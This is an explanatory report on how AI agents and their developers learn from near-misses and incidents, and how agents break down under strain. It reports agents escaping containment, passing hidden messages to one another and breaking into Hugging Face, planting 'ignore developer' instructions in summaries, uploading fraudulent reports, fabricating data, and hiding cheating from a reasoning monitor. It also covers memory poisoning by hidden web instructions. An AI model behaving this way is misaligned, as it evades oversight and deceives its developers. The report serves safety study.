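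The playbook method, ACE, raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, from 42.4% to 59.4%. It reached 57.2% without seeing the correct answers, using only signals such as whether its code ran. Labeling financial documents gives no such signals. An agent that updated its playbook during that task without correct answers saw its score fall from 70.7% to 67.3%, although it improved on a second financial task. An agent that can't tell good results from bad ones may add bad advice to its playbook.

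### Newer methods, and what agents offer now

Researchers have since improved on ACE in several ways. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the procedure for writing notes evolve along with the notes, and reports training 13.6 times as fast as ACE. Anti-Persistence, a method from Wang and colleagues, stores records of past runs and their outcomes instead of lessons. For each new task, it finds similar runs and either shows them to the agent or has the model write guidance from them, depending on which has worked better on similar tasks. It then discards the guidance.

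This gave an average success rate of 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only past runs and 49.0% for one that stored only lessons. Storing guidance instead of discarding it harmed some models much more than others. On household tasks, it lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

Li and colleagues also compared complete records with distilled lessons, using stronger models. The table shows how much the average score rose between the first and last rounds of their games.

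| How the agent carried experience over | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | +8.3 | +12.3 |
| OpenCode | +17.1 | +21.3 |

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan. For Opus 5, this freedom helped much more than any fixed procedure for writing lessons. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, improved on OpenCode with the same model, gaining 27.1 points. Its average peak score was 81.8, close to the 84.3 of the best human players, picked from 21 to 30 students per game. OpenAI's Codex also beat OpenCode when both used the same model, gaining 22.2 points against 14.5.

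An agent can store information for later use without any change to its model's weights. The agent platform OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files that the agent reads and edits directly. Developers can also add memory software such as Mem0, LangMem or Letta, which picks out facts and preferences from conversations and stores them. Wang and colleagues also mention Anthropic's Agent Skills, which are stored instructions for recurring kinds of work.

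### Further training

A developer could instead train the model on its own runs. Li and colleagues mention a method called TT-SI that does this during use, by generating training examples from cases where the agent was uncertain. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the context window and doesn't have to be retrieved, but it is much harder to inspect or delete than an entry in a playbook.

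Training can also change behavior unintentionally. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which further training on harmless data made a model less safe, but its title suggests that safety training may also survive later training for helpfulness. For now, the retailer's agent is more likely to learn from a note than from the next version of its model.

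### Why near-misses are harder to learn from than failures

All these methods need to tell good runs from bad ones, and a near-miss looks like a good run. If an agent almost deletes the retailer's orders but stops in time and finishes the job, ReasoningBank's judge would label the whole run a success, and the model would extract strategies from it. Training that rewards only the final result would reinforce the dangerous step along with the rest. AIR writes a preventive rule after an incident, so a near-miss would not trigger one.

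Machine learning researchers sometimes use "near-miss" to mean almost the reverse. In *Recycling Failures* (2026), it is a chain of reasoning that is mostly correct but goes wrong in its last few steps and scores zero. In both cases, a single grade for the final result hides useful information, but the failed reasoning at least receives a bad grade.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to what near-misses require. It proposes drawing lessons from four kinds of run: clean successes, inefficient successes, failures followed by recovery, and complete failures. A near-miss that the agent caught might count as a recovery. But if the agent avoided harm by luck, for example because a typo made its delete command fail, the run could be classed as an inefficient success, and the lesson might address the typo rather than the attempted deletion.

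### An almost-deleted database

Suppose the retailer asks its agent to delete 300 test orders from a practice copy of the database. Before running the delete command, the agent counts the matching rows and finds 84,000. It detects that it is connected to the live database, switches to the practice copy, deletes the test orders there and reports success. This near-miss makes a later episode safer only if five conditions hold.

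The agent first has to notice that something went wrong. This agent did, but only because it counted the rows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the error. The agents detected a problem in a third of the runs but never went on to remove the error. The sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and then succeeded, so agents probably notice problems more often than this suggests.

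The agent then has to **record** the event. "Removed 300 test orders" accurately reports the result but leaves out the wrong connection, the only part worth remembering. The agent has little reason to mention it, since nobody asked about it and the task is complete.

The third condition is to draw the right lesson. "Check which database you are connected to before deleting anything" would be useful. "Avoid deleting orders" is too broad, and "the row count will catch mistakes" could make the agent more careless. One event is weak evidence, and agents overgeneralize. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, an agent running on Opus 5 added a rule to its prompt against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to store each lesson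 with its evidence and a statement of when it does and doesn't apply.

The agent also has to retrieve the lesson in a later episode. The next dangerous deletion may come up when someone asks it to free disk space, and a search for similar tasks might not turn up a note about test orders. *Sentry* (2026) similarly criticizes Reflexion, ACE and ReasoningBank for selecting or supplying lessons according to the task, when failures happen partway through a run. In its analysis, lessons on average did more harm when the failure they addressed was absent than good when it occurred. It would be better to show the agent the warning just before a delete command, much as FIRE adds its instructions when they are needed.

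Finally, the agent has to apply what it retrieved. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 acted unsafely nearly half the time even when given safety guidelines. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that checks afterward whether a coding agent followed each memory it received. In its example, a stored rule required prices in whole cents, but the agent wrote 12.50 instead of 1250.

If each condition has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five hold is

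0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows why improving one part of a memory system may not help much. Perfect retrieval would raise the total only to 41%. Raising every condition to 95% would bring it to 77%.

A change outside the model can be more effective. If the agent reports the near-miss and an engineer removes its permission to delete live orders, the agent doesn't have to retrieve or apply a lesson in later episodes. That leaves three conditions, so the chance of success is 0.8³, or 51%, if the engineer acts on the report.

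Repetition helps too, which is one reason Hollnagel wants organizations to learn from near-misses. If each of three similar events has a 33% chance of leading to a safer later episode, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. But this assumes the events are independent, and an agent that leaves the wrong connection out of its report once will probably leave it out every time.

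### False, outdated and planted memories

An agent may relearn a false lesson if someone deletes it but keeps the records of the runs it influenced. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a stored rule influences the agent's next run, and the record of that run then looks like evidence for the rule. In their experiments, the links between earlier and later lessons fit this account but don't prove that the old lessons caused the new ones. Anti-Persistence doesn't fully avoid this problem, because temporary guidance also affects the runs it stores. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents that kept adding experience without consolidating it gradually lost their early gains and ended up worse than agents with no memory.

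Correct memories go out of date. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that used an old ZIP code from its memory, even though the conversation it was replying to contained a correction. Summaries also lose rarely used details, such as the name of the live database. According to *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a coding agent that compresses months of work into a fixed-size summary will inevitably drop details of this kind, including configuration values.

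Other people can plant memories in an agent. In an example from *SAFE-Mem* (2026), Alice asks her assistant to summarize a review of password managers. The page contains a hidden instruction to remember that her team has approved a product called LockNest. Three weeks later she asks which password manager to use, and the assistant recommends LockNest because of an approval she never gave. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such content can spread and be hard to remove.

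### When a note becomes a permission

Even a true memory can mislead if it loses its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something directly, such as where they live. In the other, the same claim comes from a document, a tool or the assistant, and the user never confirms it. The models wrote memories of both, using seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta.

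In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some unconfirmed claims as memories with more authority than their source had. This happened to 17.8% of the unconfirmed claims on average. The models mostly avoided the error by not storing the claims, which was the case for another 74.0%. In the next test, agents were given memories that didn't mention a source. They took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the permitted one 49.4% of the time, which means they couldn't tell the two apart.

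Stating the source in words lowered the first figure only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that specified what each memory may authorize worked much better. In a complete system that assigned these labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on permitted tasks hardly changed (39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them).

An agent that learns from its near-misses can also mistake records of its own actions for permission. In an experiment described in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed agents' action logs back into their memory for three rounds. The model that wrote the memories created 171 records of permission based only on the agent's own log, compared with 4 in a control group. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, though, and the larger effect was that agents carried out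 fewer legitimate actions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes a similar problem in the summaries agents write when they hand work over. These can contain instructions that nobody gave, which the agent later treats as its own memory. A careless log entry such as "Connected to live database, deleted test orders, no problems" might therefore become a precedent.

### Safety as memory grows

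Accumulating harmless memories can make an agent less safe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave office assistants the same 40 requests after increasingly long histories of ordinary work, and compared each answer with that of an assistant without memory. Violations included revealing one patient's details to another. In two simulated offices, the rate of violations caused by memory reached about 30% to 50% for several memory designs that search widely through old material. The rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favored recent material. These rates are much higher than in everyday use because the researchers picked requests that had caused trouble in a trial run, but the rate also rose as memories accumulated when requests were chosen at random.

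The same trend appeared in agents that work on a user's computer. An agent saved a note on how to run a routine check, then followed it in a later session and exposed passwords or other credentials. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine work to the agent's memory, exposures rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. None of the agents flagged the problem, so the exposures gave them no near-misses to learn from.

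A developer who wants to keep a note of every near-miss faces a conflict, because each note adds to the memories the agent has to search in later episodes. A filter can help. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that inspects the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of violations but also raised many false alarms.

The content of an agent's notes also matters. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories full of resentment or of past occasions when acting first had worked out well. These memories made unsafe behavior more common in all six models tested. An agent could easily remember a near-miss that ended well as another occasion when acting first worked.

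Most of these experiments use situations designed to cause problems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that such findings don't show how common the problems are in deployed systems, but still recommends separate controls on what enters an agent's memory, how long it stays and who can delete it.

### Tactics, assumptions and goals

The retailer's agent would change a tactic if it started checking its connection before each deletion. It would revise an assumption if it stopped trusting connection names and looked for other jobs that rely on them. Changing a goal might mean deciding that protecting live orders matters more than finishing the clean-up.

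These methods mostly store tactical lessons. *SEAGym* (2026) examined ACE's saved skills and found useful habits, such as checking that a finished program works. Some tasks still failed because they also specified which files should remain at the end. The agent had become better at checking its work, but it had not questioned its idea of what "finished" meant.

Stronger models sometimes revise their assumptions. Li and colleagues saw Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max test their understanding of a game's hidden rules and change it when the results didn't fit. But they also saw Opus 5 decide, after several failed attempts, that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and repeat the recipes it knew. The top three human players in each game varied their actions more from round to round than the agents did. After a worse round, these players set a new personal best in the next 33% of the time, compared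 with 22% for the agents. The comparison favors people because the researchers chose the best players after seeing their scores.

None of these methods lets an agent revise its goals. Someone else supplies the task and the standard of success, and the agent learns to meet that standard. There is good reason to keep it that way, because an agent could also conclude from a near-miss that safety checks waste time. The agent could still tell the engineer that the clean-up isn't worth the risk to live orders and leave the decision to a person, but it would have to report a problem with a task it had completed successfully.

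## What do developers learn when agents fail?

A note in an agent's memory helps only the agents that read it. The model's developer can change the model, the software around it or the rules for its use, and give that change to every customer. First, software has to log the failure, somebody has to report it, a team has to judge how serious it is, and investigators have to explain it. Engineers then build and test a fix, and the company releases it. The lesson can be lost at any of these steps.

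OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of its models' failures in 2026. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then set up a public page of "misalignment" incidents, in which a model ignores instructions or does something its developer would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 incidents by October 16.

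### From event to report

Logging is mostly automatic. The software around an agent can record its tool calls, their results and the model's written reasoning, so evidence of an incident often exists even if nobody noticed it at the time. But somebody has to look at that evidence, and during training agents take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's current safety rules. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

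| Incident | When the agents acted | When OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents left messages for one another | From May 12 | One team in late May, the wider company after an alert on July 19 |
| An agent paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September |
| An agent in a closed training environment sent questions to an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within 15 minutes |

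In August OpenAI began to require automatic monitoring of the written reasoning in such runs, which probably explains the much shorter delay in September.

The record can also be wrong. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that an unreleased model, when summarizing its earlier work, added instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of its Astra model, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehavior than before. Investigators can still see what an agent did from its tool calls, but without that reasoning they have to guess why.

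Failures at a customer's site are harder to find because people don't report what seems normal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that many AI failures look so much like ordinary work that organizations come to treat them as normal before recognizing a hazard. As a remedy, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes having a model search real conversations for signs of trouble in how users respond. The retailer's database agent works overnight with nobody replying, so this method would have few user responses to search.

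### A warning that reached the wrong people

OpenAI had an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store, although the agents had no permission to communicate. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet.

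On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the store. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or what it implied. They cleared the board by accident and allowed the tests to resume.

By July 8 the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. An alert on July 19, about seven weeks after the first team's observation, led OpenAI to investigate. The next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.

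The July 5 response changed only the parts of the system that had visibly failed. The responders treated the problem as a crashed service with a security hole. The more important fact was that agents were sharing ways around their restrictions, but knowledge of this stayed within a team that wasn't leading the response.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules for who must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that staff who receive an alert must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

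On September 20, software flagged an agent questioning an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, far longer than the 30-minute rule would allow if it applied to that alert. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes a failure to the kill switch. The August rule specified when to stop a run, but people also needed a reliable way to stop it. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

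### Who explains the incident?

The public explanation of the July break-in took about five weeks. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report. OpenAI found several contributing causes, including training that had reinforced cheating, tasks that seemed impossible, and the absence of monitors that it ran on other work.

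OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But during the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring specifically for behaviors it already knew about, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a new kind of incident.

In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* and related posts, Hochstein explains that responders have to combine their partial knowledge because the hardest software incidents cross component boundaries and no single person understands all the parts. In the OpenAI case, one team knew about the message board and another knew about the crash, and neither fact was enough by itself.

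Hochstein expects companies to have language models write their incident reports, and warns that they will learn much less as a result. Hochstein thinks using a model to gather data is fine, but writing the report forces a person to check whether the explanation fits the evidence. A model can produce a plausible account that describes a nonexistent connection between two systems or leaves out one that mattered, and it won't talk to the people involved. Engineers can test code that a model writes, but they have no such test for an incident report, and readers may believe a wrong one.

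Hochstein argues from experience and gives no measurements. People write careless reports too, and no team could write up by hand every suspicious run that automatic monitoring finds. Still, some evidence supports the warning. An earlier study found that overstated success is the most common false claim in coding agents' own reports. According to Forlini, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried on October 6 to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation.

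A model could reasonably assemble the timeline while a person writes the causal explanation. Researchers could also test machine-written reports by injecting a known fault, giving a model the logs, and checking its explanation against the real cause. Other people would write reports on the same faults for comparison.

### Where the fix goes

A developer can put a fix in several places, and each place has a different weakness. The examples come from OpenAI's responses to its 2026 incidents.

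| Place | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and surrounding software | In a later test, the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 | Protects only the runs that use it, and the July tests did not |
| Permissions and network | After September 20, engineers added blocks in two independent layers | Agents may find another route, as they did on July 8 |
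| People's procedures | Staff must pause a run after 30 minutes of doubt | Depends on a working stop mechanism |
| Training | New exercises reward a model for asking or stopping when a task is broken | Takes effect only in models trained on them, and may teach something else |

Rewarding a model for stopping fills a gap in Chen and colleagues' training method. But OpenAI has not published results on how often the new exercises lead an agent to stop a task it could have finished.

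### When training teaches the wrong lesson

Training can also change an agent's behavior before anyone has noticed an incident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. If an agent cheats and the grader doesn't detect it, the model learns to cheat more.

In one of the incidents that OpenAI rated critical, a model got past a block on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that earlier training probably rewarded successful cheating and so contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in,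 attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of tools became more common, and training reinforced them.

A deliberate correction can also go wrong. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. A second model read its written reasoning, and the first model received less reward if that reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the first model learned to hide its intention and still cheated often.

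Training penalized the agent for mentioning cheating, so the agent became less likely to mention it. A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the fix was working. The change also removed evidence that investigators would need after an incident. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning. Developers can still penalize the cheating itself when other evidence reveals it, such as a change to a file the agent had no reason to touch.

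This is an example of the wrong lesson Hollnagel describes. It has a wider effect than a false note in one agent's memory, because a mistake in training affects every copy of the resulting model.

### Testing and release

OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared, explored other machines, and tried for no good reason to log in to some that belonged to other employees. The logins failed, so the attempt fits the definition of a near-miss. If nobody investigates it further because it was rated low severity, OpenAI will lose a chance to learn from it without serious harm having occurred.

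A replay can only show that a fix works on incidents that have already happened. In another post, Hochstein criticizes engineers for judging a safeguard by how many past incidents it would have prevented, and suggests treating it as something that improves the odds. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack its containment, which may reveal ways out that no agent has yet used.

Release now involves more checks. According to 日本時事新聞, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally the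 documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable ones from September 20 to October 1. If learning means changed behavior, this is good evidence that OpenAI learned something. It is too early to judge whether the changes will prevent a different kind of incident.

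### Near-miss reporting in aviation

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Analysts read each report, sometimes call the sender for details, remove anything that could identify the person, and add the report to a public database. They also warn the authorities about urgent hazards. NASA does not regulate airlines. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

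The system works because people who nearly caused an accident often know things that no instrument recorded, and they will share them if it is safe. An agent has no license to lose, and its developer can read the log without its consent. But the experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that penalizing an agent after an honest statement can also make honest statements rarer, even if the agent does not fear punishment.

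OpenAI's own reporting depends on its employees. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure. Since September, any employee has also been able to flag a suspected misalignment incident for review. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, especially if they involve other organizations. OpenAI also investigates any failure of its safeguards, including near-misses that caused no harm.

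The biggest difference from aviation is that OpenAI receives the reports, investigates them and decides what to publish. It knew that agents had taken over a German-language coding wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits, but it did not disclose the incident until outside researchers had documented it. The company's explanation was that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. An aviation analyst would have good reason to want similar cases too, because repetition shows that a hazard is common.

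Delay also prevents others from learning. The four incidents that OpenAI added to its page in mid-October all happened in June, and Forlini reports that the company didn't know about three of them until August or September. Until a developer finds such an incident and reports it, an organization whose system the agent entered may not know it has a weakness to repair.

Outside scrutiny is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company under agreed rules on publication. They have some of NASA's independence, but they assess one company at its invitation. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework for disclosure. Aviation's database, by contrast, contains reports from people at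 many airlines, so it can reveal a pattern even when each airline has encountered a hazard only once.

### What the law requires

Neither of the two main laws requires developers to report near-misses in general. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority.

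Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm. For example, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. One category requires no harm, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Few near-misses would meet all those conditions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover the OpenAI incidents.

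Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it gave the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026. The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious harm and security breaches. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category.

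A law could define incidents more broadly to include events that could have caused harm but did not, as Wei and Heim (2025) do in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. But if the requirement covered every blocked command from every agent, the regulator would soon have more reports than it could read. Confidential reporting of a narrower group of events, such as cases where an agent got past at least one safeguard, would be more manageable.

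### One fix for every copy

After a failure, an AI developer can change the instructions or weights on its own servers, and every agent that uses them works differently the next day. An airline has to retrain its pilots after a near-miss, and some will forget. The developer can also combine evidence from thousands of customers. If an agent deletes the wrong records once in every 100,000 jobs, a single retailer might never see it happen, but a developer whose customers run a million jobs a week would expect about ten cases each week.

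The developer's distance from the work is a disadvantage. Suppose the developer responds to those ten cases by training its next model to ask for confirmation before every deletion. The retailer's agent, which runs at 3 a.m., now waits until morning for an answer. After a week the engineer gives it standing approval for all deletions, which leaves less protection than before. The problem may have been that the live database and the practice copy have similar names. The engineer could fix that in an afternoon, but the developer may never find out.

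A fix may also address only the reported case. Suppose agents cause 100 harmful events a month, and 10 of them involve deleting records from the wrong database. A filter on delete commands that is 90% effective prevents 9 events. If 60 of the 100 share a cause, such as misreading which system the agent is connected to, a fix for that cause prevents 30 even if it is only 50% effective. The filter would still look better in a replay of the reported case, because it is more likely to prevent that particular event.

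Other organizations can dismiss an incident by focusing on how it differs from their own situation, and so miss its lesson. Richard Cook and David Woods called this habit "distancing through differencing" in a 2006 paper. They described a chemical fire at a factory whose staff already knew of a similar fire at one of the company's overseas plants. The staff had attributed that fire to the other plant's circumstances, so they learned little from it.

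An AI developer could dismiss the Hugging Face break-in in the same way, because it involved an unreleased model, reduced safeguards and a flaw in one company's software store. But Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins during its own cybersecurity tests. The retailer could also dismiss the PocketOS deletion, because its agent runs on a different model and its cloud provider keeps separate backups.

Some differences do matter, and no organization can act on every incident it hears about. To decide whether to act on one, an organization can list the conditions that made the incident possible and check its own systems for each. At PocketOS, those conditions included a powerful access token that the agent could find and a single call that deleted both the data and the backups. The retailer's engineer can search for such a token today, whichever model the retailer's agent uses.

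## How do agents collapse under strain or get stuck?

Searching for a stray access token protects the retailer against incidents like the one at PocketOS. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat, 2011) describes three more general ways in which very different systems tend to fail. Decompensation is the collapse of a system that has exhausted its capacity to adapt while new problems keep arriving. Getting stuck means continuing to rely on behavior that worked before conditions changed. Working at cross-purposes means that two or more units each serve their own goals at the expense of the whole. An agent that works alone can't fail in this third way, but it can still decompensate or get stuck.

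Urban firefighting, one of the fields they draw on, shows how this happens. At a large fire, a commander may seem to be keeping up by sending in one crew after another as the flames spread, until the fire reaches a new floor and no crew is left. More crews take time to arrive, so the commander has to call them while the ones on the scene still appear to be coping. A crew gets stuck if it keeps fighting from inside a building whose roof has begun to sag, because that approach worked at its last fifty fires.

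### How compensation hides a growing problem

Decompensation has two phases. At first the system compensates for a growing problem, so its results look normal. Then it can't compensate any further, and performance collapses. An autopilot can decompensate when ice builds up on one wing. It holds the wings level by applying more and more opposite control, so the pilots see level flight. When it reaches its limit it disconnects, and the aircraft may roll sharply. Before that happens, pilots can tell how hard the autopilot is working from the position of the control wheel, but not from the level wings.

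The same thing can happen with a simple retry rule. Suppose an agent's software retries a failed tool call up to three times, so each call gets at most four attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, a call succeeds with probability 1 − f⁴ and takes 1 + f + f² + f³ attempts on average.

| Attempts that fail | Calls that succeed | Attempts per call |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
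| 20% | 99.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 97.4% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 87.0% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 34.4% | 3.4 |

When the tool fails on 40% of attempts, the share of successful calls has dropped by less than 3 points, but the agent is making over 60% more attempts. An engineer watching only the success rate would probably do nothing, but would see the trouble much earlier by also watching attempts per call.

A limit on resources makes the collapse steeper. If a nightly job needs 1,000 calls and the agent may make 2,000 attempts, about 998 calls succeed when the tool fails 20% of the time, and 974 when it fails 40% of the time. At 60%, the agent uses up its attempts before the job ends and only 800 calls succeed, and at 90% only 200 succeed. If the tool is failing because too many programs are using it, an agent that doubles its requests by retrying overloads it further.

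Attempts per call is an imperfect measure. Hard jobs need more attempts than easy ones, so the engineer has to compare tonight's figure with the usual figure for the same job. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but when a server is down for an hour, all four attempts fail for the same reason.

A worse problem is that some compensation takes almost no effort. An agent that can't get the data it needs may make up a substitute, as some of the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested did. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' conduct describes similar behavior in training. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes fabricated data to finish computer-use tasks whose flaws made the intended solution unavailable, reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. Reckless or dishonest acts with that excuse turned up in only about 0.025% of its training episodes. But an agent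 that makes up data this way makes no extra attempts and reports no error, so neither the success rate nor the effort gauge would reveal the fault, and somebody has to check the data itself.

### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Long tasks are the obvious place to look for decompensation in agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, though it could save notes.

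Each step was easy, and some runs went very well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model had runs that broke down.

The trigger was usually trivial. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its assistant program to stock the machine that morning. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In another run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and went about 1,300 messages without making a real one.

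Most of these breakdowns were not decompensation, even though some of the agents had traded normally for weeks, because the agents had not run out of anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. A full context window was not the cause either. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its window had filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before, and across the models the two dates were barely correlated (0.17). In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

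A decompensating system works harder and harder before it fails. In its longest runs, o3-mini instead spent stretches doing little except waiting for the next day, and its net worth stopped growing and then fell. These agents had stopped using capacity they still had. They had settled on a false account of what had happened, which is closer to getting stuck than to decompensating.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered without help. Early in a run, it wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for a long time, found that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine, and resumed selling.

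### How newer models do

Those models are now nearly two years old, and newer ones do much better on a harder version of the test. This version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017, up from $5,478. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes the test's makers, Andon Labs, as saying that the best models no longer struggle to stay coherent over a long run. In a competitive version with three rival machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

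These scores are far below the estimate of about $63,000 that Epoch AI gives for a strong human strategy. But an agent can fall short of that by making mediocre deals all year, without collapsing. Each score is also an average of several runs, so a good score can include a run that fell apart.

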